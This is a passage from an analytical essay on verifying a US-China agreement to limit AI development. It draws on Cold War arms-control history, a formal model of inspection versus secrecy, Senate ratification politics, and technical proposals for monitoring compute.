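China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote the next day that "hostile forces" were using AI-generated content to spread political rumours. Chinese diplomats have been more conciliatory. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. The current ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent in November and urged the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations and manage their differences properly, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

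Some American proposals would test which model fits China better. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat may persuade Chinese leaders to negotiate if they are seeking advantage, but if they mainly fear containment, they will see it as further containment. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, is more hopeful. He thinks the two countries may be closer than they seem in some areas, such as preventing AI systems from acting in ways their makers did not intend, which both governments have reason to do.

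The two countries suspect each other of different things. Americans who oppose a deal often predict that China would cheat. The Chinese officials and experts accuse the United States of wanting to stay ahead, and say little about whether it would secretly break an agreement. SIPRI recounts a similar observation by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the nuclear arms talks of 1969 to 1972. In more than two years, the closest his Soviet counterparts came to suggesting that the United States might violate an agreement was a remark that a state could evade its terms by building up its allies' forces.

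In the formula, the American fear raises c and the Chinese complaint lowers G. Better inspections could reassure an American who expects China to cheat, but they would do little for a Chinese official who thinks the agreement is meant to keep China in second place, because the agreement could do that even if both sides fully complied.

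## Secrecy, open societies and the cost of being inspected

Secrecy makes a state harder to watch from outside, so a rival demands more inspection. It also means inspectors will learn more once inside, so the secretive state has more to lose by admitting them. An open state already reveals a lot, so inspectors learn less from a visit. An open state and a closed one can therefore disagree about inspection even if both intend to comply.

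### What an open society gives away

American conservatives thought during the Cold War that this difference in openness made arms treaties unfair. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1987 that Moscow could check American compliance by following the news, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington faced obsessive Soviet secrecy. It gave the example of the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile. If Western analysts counted 440 launchers and the two sides agreed to cut the force by half, the West would expect 220 to remain. But if Moscow really had 800 and scrapped only 220, it would keep 580.

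SIPRI agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union were very different. The United States published defence budgets and an annual report from its defence secretary, trade journals discussed new weapons in detail, and officials leaked information. Open Soviet sources contained almost nothing comparable. Early in the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, even the Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons, because their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them.

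SIPRI thought that people exaggerated the problem of Soviet secrecy. It cited William Colby, the former CIA director, who said that American intelligence had learned to penetrate Soviet secrecy about weapons and forces. Late in the SALT II talks of the 1970s, the Soviets handed over official numbers for their heavy bombers and missile launchers, so Heritage was wrong to say that they never released data on their weapons. The head of the Soviet delegation remarked that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history."

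The best evidence against Colby is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States considered a treaty violation. Heritage reports that American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there. The Soviets had not finished the radar when the Americans found it, so the delay did limited damage. A similar delay would matter more for AI, because a large hidden data centre could finish a forbidden training run in about a month.

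American hawks now apply the argument to China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect American courts to make companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies do not. They also think verification is impossible because companies keep their models secret, but this objection applies to both countries, since the strongest American models are secret too.

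### The least a monitor needs and the most a rival can allow

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to show how secrecy can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. One state might acquire new arms, and the other monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers the other a share of what they are disputing. Under a deal, the monitored state receives a larger share in return for not arming.

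In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, there are no inspectors and the monitoring state relies on its own satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols mean the following:

- k is what the monitored state would spend in one period on trying to arm.
- λ is the chance that this attempt succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt.
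- δ is the value of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now, and is less than 1.
- W is what the monitored state would expect from a conflict once it had the new arms.
- V is what it would expect if the deal collapsed before it had them.
- S is the surplus, meaning the total value that the two sides save by keeping the deal.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is what a cheating state puts at risk. The state could lose the surplus because the new arms appear, which everyone in the model is assumed to notice, or because the attempt to arm fails and monitoring detects it.

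Suppose that the dispute is worth 1,000 and that a conflict now would leave 600 for the monitoring state and 200 for the monitored state. S and V are then both 200. New arms would raise the monitored state's prospects in a conflict to 700, so W is 700. If k is 18, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 500 − 18, or 72. The amount at risk is 36 + 144τ, which reaches 72 when τ, the probability of detection, is 0.25. If the monitoring state's satellites and spies provide a probability of only 0.1, it has to ask for inspections.

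Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected, but they may also show the monitoring state where to attack or which forces are weak. If it learns enough, it will do better by starting a conflict than by keeping the deal. The model therefore includes a second condition, which limits how much the monitored state can safely reveal. With the numbers above, the deal fails once inspections raise the expected value of a conflict for the monitoring state from 600 to more than 720.

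The table shows what happens if everything that inspectors reveal helps the monitoring state in a conflict and hurts the other equally.

| Value of secrets revealed per extra 0.1 of detection | Least detection the monitoring state needs | Most the monitored state can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

In the middle row, any detection probability from 0.30 to 0.70 will support a deal. In the bottom row, no probability works, because the monitoring state needs at least 0.50 and the other state can allow at most 0.34. They will fight or race, although a deal would save them a combined 200. The minimum detection probability rises down the table because the revealed secrets strengthen the monitoring state. It then demands a larger share, which leaves less to reward the other state for complying.

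Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, two states could always agree on enough inspection, however strong the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating alone would therefore not explain why arms control is rare.

That conclusion depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short enough for the monitoring state to react before the other has armed very much. This may not hold for AI, because a short training run might finish before anybody could respond. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the temptation would be 207 and the amount at risk only 180 even with perfect detection, so no inspections would be good enough. The model also leaves out false alarms.

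Satellites and spies detect less in a closed society, so its rival needs more from inspectors. Those inspectors are also more likely to come across other secrets, especially if the armed forces run the sites. Coe and Vaynman expect two open states to reach agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed one, but they leave that prediction for others to test.

### Britain's empty cupboard

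Democracies have refused inspections too. The treaties that limited the great powers' battleships, signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that none were necessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one.

Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could quickly raise more troops. Allied inspectors had already supervised Germany's disarmament, and British and French officials thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement to be sure Germany remained weaker.

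Britain refused inspection because it did not want to reveal how weak its forces were. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. A year later, the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and French inspectors would have discovered that the promise was worth little. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about its defences in the Philippines.

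Both countries had elected governments and a free press. A society's general openness is therefore only a rough guide to how it will react to a particular inspection. Its reaction also depends on what inspectors would find.

### Inspect first or disarm first?

The United States and the Soviet Union began arguing about inspection less than a year after the first atomic bombs. On 14 June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would give up control of its own programme in stages, only as the authority showed it could enforce the rules. Five days later the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons first and then work out how to check compliance.

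Each plan left the other side exposed. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy those bombs before anybody could check that the Soviets were not building their own. SIPRI nevertheless thinks both governments were sincere. The Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without controls, while the Soviets considered inspection without disarmament espionage. A Soviet ambassador later complained that discussing controls first was like arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

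In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory and would hand over complete blueprints of its military establishments. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and photographs could have reassured them. But SIPRI points out that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked good information about their location. Open Skies could have supplied that information. Moscow refused, although two months earlier it had offered to accept foreign control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

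That offer suggests that the Soviets objected less to foreigners than to what they might see. In 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they had little to hide. In a 1963 paper that Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, American analysts concluded that Moscow's main worry about inspection was that it would reveal targets. Few internal Soviet papers are available to check this American guess, but the Soviet Union, as the weaker nuclear power, had good reason to worry.

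SIPRI cites a count of verification proposals that seems to show a large difference between the two countries. Of the 22 American proposals, 20 included some intrusive monitoring, compared with six of the nine Soviet ones. American officials were therefore wrong to say that the Soviets had never been willing to discuss on-site inspection.

The count is weaker evidence of how much inspection each side would have accepted. Some of the Soviet offers were part of plans for complete disarmament that had no chance of success. On the American side, President Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and he must have known that they would probably refuse. A state that is confident of a refusal can offer to open its own sites with little risk of having to do so.

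Americans were much less keen on inspection when they imagined being inspected themselves. Colby doubted that Lockheed, which built secret aircraft, would like to see "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works." In 1951 the CIA had tried to work out which side would learn more from inspections. It thought the United States would pick up more general information, because Soviet society was so closed, but the Soviets would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research.

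In 1984 the US defense secretary's office wanted a chemical weapons treaty to allow inspectors into any military or government-owned facility. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected because the treaty would have opened sensitive American sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection.

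### When military and civilian uses look alike

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this problem together, and they apply their work to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They argue that outsiders need closer inspection when they cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and that inspectors will come across more unrelated secrets when armed forces and businesses use it widely.

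Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they will learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Many states have accepted such inspections. Warships have the second problem, because navies and merchant fleets use ships for so many purposes. But a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so spies can count battleships from outside.

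A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to wreck it, and by the 1970s armed forces and companies were using satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Soviets wanted to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. American officials decided that a ban would need inspections and that inspections would reveal too much.

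Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone". Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control altogether, illustrate this with a single model that could, on the same day, help a lawyer with a case, a criminal with scam emails and a biologist with a new protein. An inspector would find the same equipment in the building each time.

This is a serious objection to rules about how armed forces use AI. It is a weaker objection to a cap on training, because the cap would apply to every large run whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to measure the amount of computing but would not need to know whether the finished model was for a bank or an air force.

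Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option that the great powers had between the wars, which was to ban the manufacture of all motor vehicles. This would have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check but deprived the powers' economies of cars and lorries. A pause on all large training runs would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, but would harm the civilian economy much more. It would also leave the problem of secrecy unsolved, since inspectors measuring computing would still be visiting sites full of other secrets.

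Vaynman and Volpe propose an alternative to a treaty: an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks. This could help governments that want others to know which of their systems are military, but a government trying to cheat would leave the watermark off.

### Which country is more open about AI?

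The United States and China are open about different things, so the Cold War contrast between an open United States and a closed Soviet Union is too simple for them.

American companies are fairly open about their large data centres, which they announce and raise money for in public. President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, in January 2025. Such announcements can mislead. Dodge and Hochberg say that spending on Stargate has fallen far behind the original plan, so a Chinese analyst who took the announcement at face value would have overestimated American computing power. Suppliers can also reveal a site, because data centres need many specialised parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' public statements among the ways to find hidden data centres.

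The same companies are much more secretive about their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, but they keep the weights of their leading models and most of their training methods secret. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, no law requires American developers to disclose most of the information outsiders would need to follow their work, so they release only some of it, voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Other governments had no reliable way to know this before the announcement.

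Chinese developers have often been more open in this respect. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which means that anybody could download its weights and run it. Published weights also help outsiders to estimate how much computing a developer used. DeepSeek said that it had trained V3, the model on which it based R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and that the model used about 37 billion of its parameters for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about

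6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of a 10^26 cap. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the files, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. The calculation also doesn't cover models that companies keep private, including some of Alibaba's largest.

China is more closed about its chips and the state's activities. American export controls give its companies a strong reason to hide which chips they have and where they got them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reporters have also found Chinese organisations looking for access to such chips through foreign cloud services. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might learn enough about its suppliers for Washington to cut off the supply. If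 they found fewer chips than expected, they would reveal a weakness, as French inspectors would have done in Britain.

Whether inspections would hurt China or the United States more depends on what the inspectors examine. A count of chips would probably hurt China more, because American companies already publicise much of their computing power. Checks on how the chips were being used would probably hurt the United States more while it is ahead, because they could expose the models and methods that give it its lead.

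Theft is also a bigger danger than it was with missiles. A spy who saw a Soviet missile could report on its design, but the United States would still have had to build its own. If a spy copies a model's weights, the rival has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. Some American advocates of cooperation want to avoid this risk entirely. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep access to American models out of the talks.

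Military work would be sensitive for both the United States and China. The American armed forces buy AI from companies that also serve the public, and China has an official policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and its military. Where civilian and military projects share a site, neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine the machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects political obstacles to be especially severe for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

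### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

Engineers may be able to weaken the trade-off by controlling what inspectors learn. One simple step, which Scher and Thiergart recommend, is to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other data centres. Inspectors could then watch the AI centres closely without learning much else.

Another idea is to replace some human inspectors with software. A human inspector remembers what they see, whereas a government can design a program to report one result and keep nothing else. An article on the legal website Lawfare describes how cryptography could let one country run an agreed program on its private data while the other confirms, without seeing the data, that the right program and data were used. A treaty might require the program to report only whether a training run had exceeded the cap.

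*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends this to military sites. Devices attached to the chips would record the chips' activity. The data centre would stay disconnected from outside networks, and only a minimal statement of compliance would leave it. Both countries would have to trust the devices, and each might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in them.

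Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether a state was complying. States would also have to trust this inspectorate, and a government can lose that trust, as happened with the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, which the CIA reportedly used to spy. Chinese and Western researchers have started to examine such problems together, most recently in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

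None of these methods can check a data centre that inspectors do not know about. The IFP, an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing power, which would reveal no American secrets to China and would not need Chinese permission. In the 1970s, better satellites made it possible to monitor missiles this way and to reach agreements without inspectors, but for AI, satellites would mainly help to find data centres.

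## Hawks, legislatures and agencies at home

A leader who negotiates inspections with a rival also has to persuade people at home that the inspections are good enough. The rival therefore has to satisfy both the leader and anyone who can block the agreement.

### Whose approval counts

A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 do. Suppose everybody in Washington shares State A's view of the stakes, and the president puts the chance of cheating at 0.2 and so would accept a detection probability of 0.6. Fifty-five senators agree with the president. Another 15 put the chance of cheating at 0.4 and need a detection probability of 0.85, and the remaining 30 put it at 0.8 and need 0.975.

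A simple majority would approve a treaty with 0.6, but the president needs 67 votes and therefore has to ask the rival for 0.85, although most senators think that unnecessary. The 30 most suspicious senators have no influence in this example, because the treaty can pass without them. But if an election replaced four of the 15 waverers with senators as suspicious as those 30, the requirement would rise to 0.975.

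A US president needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and the losing side could continue the fight in the press. SIPRI thought this need for wide approval did more than Soviet secrecy to make verification such a problem for the United States. In Moscow, only a few people at the top needed reassurance. They disagreed about arms control, but they were politically similar enough to agree on what the intelligence meant, or to risk a treaty they could not fully verify.

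SIPRI thought Soviet leaders distrusted American intentions at least as much as Americans distrusted Soviet ones. In the SALT II talks, the Soviets worried about cruise missiles because satellites cannot show whether one carries a nuclear warhead. They reportedly offered to limit the encryption of their missile-test data if the United States would give up cruise missiles entirely. They may also have been using American concern about encryption to get rid of the missiles.

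A president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds rule. Richard Nixon submitted part of the first SALT deal in 1972 as an agreement rather than a treaty, so it needed only simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Jimmy Carter considered doing this with SALT II but decided against it because he thought it would look like a trick to evade the Senate.

### SALT II in the Senate

SALT II, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, would have limited long-range missiles and bombers. Earlier that year, the revolution in Iran had shut down two American listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. The Soviets had also started to encrypt some of their telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. American analysts used telemetry to learn about features of a missile that satellites could not photograph. Newsweek's *The Key SALT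 Issue* (1979) reported that a former CIA clerk had sold the Soviets the manual for an American spy satellite for $3,000.

Carter was satisfied with a plan to replace the Iranian posts. "It doesn't get it all back," one of his aides told Newsweek, "but it's sufficient." Several senators disagreed. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that nobody could legitimately call the treaty verifiable. John Glenn, a Democrat and former astronaut, had spent hundreds of hours studying the problem, and many colleagues looked to him for guidance, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky*.

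In April, Glenn planned to propose three verification measures of his own in a speech at a submarine ceremony. Carter rang him and argued for half an hour, and Glenn cut the passage. Rosalynn Carter, who also spoke at the ceremony, promised that when her husband signed a treaty, "it will be verifiable." The administration privately thought its monitoring was sufficient but was publicly promising something closer to certainty.

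Secrecy helped the critics, who could allege any gap in American monitoring they liked, while officials could not answer without revealing how it worked. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that listening posts in Turkey could not replace those in Iran because the Caucasus Mountains would block the signals from the early part of each test. A White House aide complained that the answers to such charges were "three categories above top secret."

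The public could hardly tell who was right. *Politics of verification*, a 1985 article in World Policy Journal, argued that both sides exaggerated. Supporters of arms control often said that American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents drew up long lists of alleged violations.

Senators also suspected, with some reason, that officials had hidden evidence from them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) said that officials had for a time withheld intelligence about possible violations of the first SALT deal from colleagues who needed it. Congress had not received the monitoring intelligence either, because it had no committee overseeing such matters. Jake Garn, a Republican on the Select Committee, went further that September in a speech titled *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information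 Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. Meanwhile, SIPRI says, current and former intelligence officers kept a group of sceptical senators well supplied with arguments and information.

The committee thought the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or nearly high confidence and most limits on the weapons' features with moderate to high confidence. It had low confidence in monitoring some other provisions. But it also found that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor overall, since without it the Soviets could hide whatever they liked. If the Senate had rejected the treaty because of weak monitoring, it would therefore have made monitoring harder.

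American presidents also have to state their doubts in writing, because Congress requires the government to evaluate how well it could verify an arms control agreement. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that other governments had no such duty.

A poor evaluation does not prevent approval. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though American officials had consistently judged it hard to verify. In 1976 the US arms control agency explained that biological weapons were of doubtful military use, so Soviet cheating would not have upset the balance between the nuclear powers. L in the formula was therefore small. Opponents can still quote an evaluation that expresses low confidence, and supporters who describe an AI limit as a matter of survival could not reply that cheating would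 matter little.

### Would better detection change the objector's mind?

Some people who complain about verification would oppose the agreement anyway. One way to identify them is to ask whether they would accept it if detection improved.

*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) describes where several senators stood on the SALT treaty by late July 1979. Glenn said he would support the treaty if his questions about verification were resolved. He wanted both countries to announce every missile test in advance and stop encrypting telemetry, and he wanted the Senate to hear about any complaint either side made under the treaty. Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican, had studied the Intelligence Committee's 14-volume report and concluded that the treaty was verifiable, but he still intended to vote against it.

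Goldwater was candid about this, but a less candid opponent could have kept objecting to the monitoring. In the formula, such an opponent sees no gain (G) from the agreement even if the rival complies. If G is zero, only perfect detection would be acceptable, and if G is negative, even perfect detection would not be enough.

SIPRI suspected the Reagan administration of using verification as cover for opposing a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Officials said that nobody could verify a ban, but one analysis that SIPRI quotes found that many of them opposed the very idea. Other analysts made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable.

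The American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons had an obvious interest in continuing to test them. During the test-ban talks of the 1950s and 1960s, Edward Teller and other senior scientists encouraged their laboratories to think up ways the Soviets might cheat. One idea was to explode a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Years later, laboratory administrators helped talk President Carter out of a complete ban. SIPRI also found an article by a Livermore scientist that opposed a ban without mentioning verification. It argued that a ban would harm American security and technology even if both sides kept to it.

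A biased objector may be sincere, because seismic readings have wide margins of error and someone who has spent a career designing bombs may choose the most cautious interpretation. The cavity idea also isn't wrong just because its supporters have an interest in testing. Other agencies had biases too. The State Department usually accepted weaker verification than the Pentagon, and the CIA was relatively optimistic about verification until critics, including an outside panel known as Team B, attacked its estimates in the mid-1970s. Intelligence agencies may also favour treaty terms that make spying easier, whether or not those terms help with verification.

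The test can also give the wrong answer for both sincere and insincere objectors. A senator with State A's stakes who was 99 per cent sure that the Soviets would cheat would need a detection probability of 0.999. That senator might be sincere, but no realistic improvement in detection would win their vote. An insincere objector can agree that better detection would help, then object to another gap once detection improves. A better test is to ask objectors to name their conditions in advance, as Glenn did, and see whether they support the agreement once negotiators have met them.

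### Why hawks find it easier

Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist when he visited Mao Zedong's China in 1972, and Americans still say that "only Nixon could go to China". Kreps, Saunders and Schultz tested this idea on arms control in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) and concluded that a dovish president can also win support for a treaty but usually has to give up more to get it.

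Their argument starts from a mathematical model in which the president knows whether the rival will keep an agreement, but the legislator with the deciding vote does not. A very dovish president wants to cut arms anyway, and so might sign a treaty that the rival will break, which a hawk would be unlikely to do. So that legislator learns more from a hawk's signature than from a dove's.

For example, suppose that a senator with State A's stakes initially puts the chance of cheating at 0.5. The senator believes that any president would sign a treaty that the rival would keep, but that if the rival would cheat, a hawk would sign with a probability of 0.1 and a dove with a probability of 0.6. If a hawk signs, the senator's estimate of cheating falls to 0.09, and the senator would accept the treaty without monitoring. If a dove signs, the estimate falls only to 0.375, and the senator needs a detection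 probability of 0.83.

A dovish president can close this gap by finding a respected hawk in Congress who has seen the intelligence and will endorse the treaty. The hawk can demand a side payment, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement can still be credible, because in the model the hawk would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty, so other legislators can learn something from the size of the payment.

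Kreps and colleagues then compare two pairs of treaties, each pair with one treaty from a Republican president and one from a Democrat. Nixon's 1972 agreements passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, although Democrats controlled it. He promised the armed forces a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined" to pursue both anyway.

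Carter had a much harder time with SALT II. Henry Jackson, the leading hawk among Senate Democrats, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Baker came out against it soon after Carter signed it. The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on defence. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, compared with the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months and announced an increase of about 4 per cent in December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on ratification.

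The other two treaties came after the Cold War. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously. Barack Obama's New START treaty passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after he had agreed to a major programme to modernise American nuclear weapons.

The same pattern holds over a longer period. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major agreements with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, none of which drew more than six opposing votes in the Senate. Democratic presidents signed the other six. The Senate approved four of those, never voted on SALT II, and rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

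Fifteen agreements are too few to prove much, and the two pairs of treaties are not perfect matches. Events in Iran and Afghanistan hurt Carter, and nothing comparable hurt Nixon. Republicans may also vote against Democratic presidents only to deny them a success, and Kreps and colleagues admit that this is hard to distinguish from hawkishness. Still, their account of the bargaining is persuasive, because Nunn said what he wanted in exchange for his support and Carter gave him part of it.

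Side payments to win senators' support could be more awkward for AI limits than for missile limits. Spending more on tanks did not make it easier to break a limit on missiles. But if senators wanted more government data centres in return for supporting a training cap, the president would be building what the US would need to break the cap, and China would have reason to question the purpose.

### Hawks in closed systems

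A leader who doesn't need a Senate to ratify a treaty may still need the consent of generals or security chiefs. The Soviet armed forces tightly controlled information about weapons, withholding it even from Soviet diplomats. If they also controlled the intelligence about American compliance, they could have made the United States appear to be cheating whenever a treaty threatened their plans.

SIPRI looked for signs of this and found little. Moscow's handling of compliance disputes did not suggest a military bias, so the political leaders were presumably able to restrain the generals. Ralph Earle, who led the American side late in the SALT II talks, thought that Soviet willingness to accept inspectors under a test ban might not extend to a ban on chemical weapons. SIPRI suggested that different agencies might have held different views. These were guesses by outsiders who had very little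 evidence.

Even less is known about China's position on AI. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, and the committee of the national legislature that ratifies treaties is very unlikely to defy him. Resistance would more plausibly come from the armed forces, which might not want inspectors at sites they share with companies, or from the Ministry of State Security, whose work includes catching foreign spies. Nobody has published good evidence of what either thinks about limits on AI, or of whether Xi would overrule them.

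In the autumn, China's intelligence chief wrote about hostile forces while its diplomats talked about cooperation. Spy chiefs and diplomats tend to sound different because they have different jobs, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree. If China rejected an inspection plan, American negotiators might not be able to tell whether Xi or one of his agencies had refused. Chinese negotiators could measure some of the opposition in the United States by counting votes in the Senate.

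### Washington in 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will have 56 senators in their caucus, according to *Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader* (Stevenson, 2026). Even if all of them supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland organised the 17 Democratic senators' September letter to Trump. The senators compared an agreement with China to US-Soviet nuclear arms control, IANS reported. They wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to text published by the Senate Commerce Committee, but did not say how good the verification should be. Most Democratic senators did not sign. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump at the time to restrict China's access to AI chips.

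Van Hollen then challenged Schumer for the leadership and lost on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The contest was largely about the party's direction and the Senate's rules, so it is little evidence of support for or opposition to an AI treaty. Van Hollen wants tighter controls on technology exports, which were part of the AI plan described in Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026). A senator can want both a deal with China and fewer chips for China, although Beijing may find it hard to believe that anyone wants both.

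Prominent Republicans have talked more about winning. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in June, Tim Scott said the United States could not let China gain an edge in AI, and Jim Banks said no contest mattered more for America's future. Neither was discussing an agreement, but senators who think like this would see little gain in mutual restraint, so better inspections alone probably wouldn't win their votes. A deal does have some support on the right. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urges Trump to negotiate a strong international agreement with Xi.

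Trump rejected limits on AI development in remarks at the United Nations shortly before the senators wrote to him, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos (2026). His officials have been arguing publicly about chips rather than limits. Bessent wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thinks selling them could make China dependent on American suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The dispute grew worse after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal over Chinese access to the company's chips. Trump said he understood "both sides" and put off a decision, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

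This division could help an agreement. Bessent leads the AI talks with China and is the tougher of the two on chips, so suspicious senators might believe him if he said a deal was safe. Trump's dislike of limits would also make his signature more convincing. But he has said he does not want to "insult China", according to Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026), which may make him less credible to the Republicans who distrust Beijing most.

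Trump could try to avoid the Senate. He agreed to the AI dialogue in September and the understanding on military AI in November without a vote. If he made an AI limit the same way, his standard of detection would matter more than any senator's. But Congress would probably have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter the data centres of private American companies. The next president could also abandon an informal deal more easily than a treaty, so Chinese leaders would have to judge how long the United States would keep its side.

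## Team B and the use of worst-case estimates

Presidents and senators depend on intelligence agencies to tell them what a rival is doing, so a change in the agencies' estimates can change how much detection a government demands. In 1976 the US government let a group of critics study its secret intelligence on the Soviet Union and write a competing assessment. The critics, known as Team B, relied heavily on worst-case estimates, which fill gaps in the evidence with the most dangerous plausible assumption.

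### Three panels

Every year, the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates understated the threat. In 1975 it asked for outsiders to check them. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in June 1976. Pipes recounts in *Team B* (1986) that the board's executive secretary later said an internal study of the CIA's record had been so damning that Bush had no choice.

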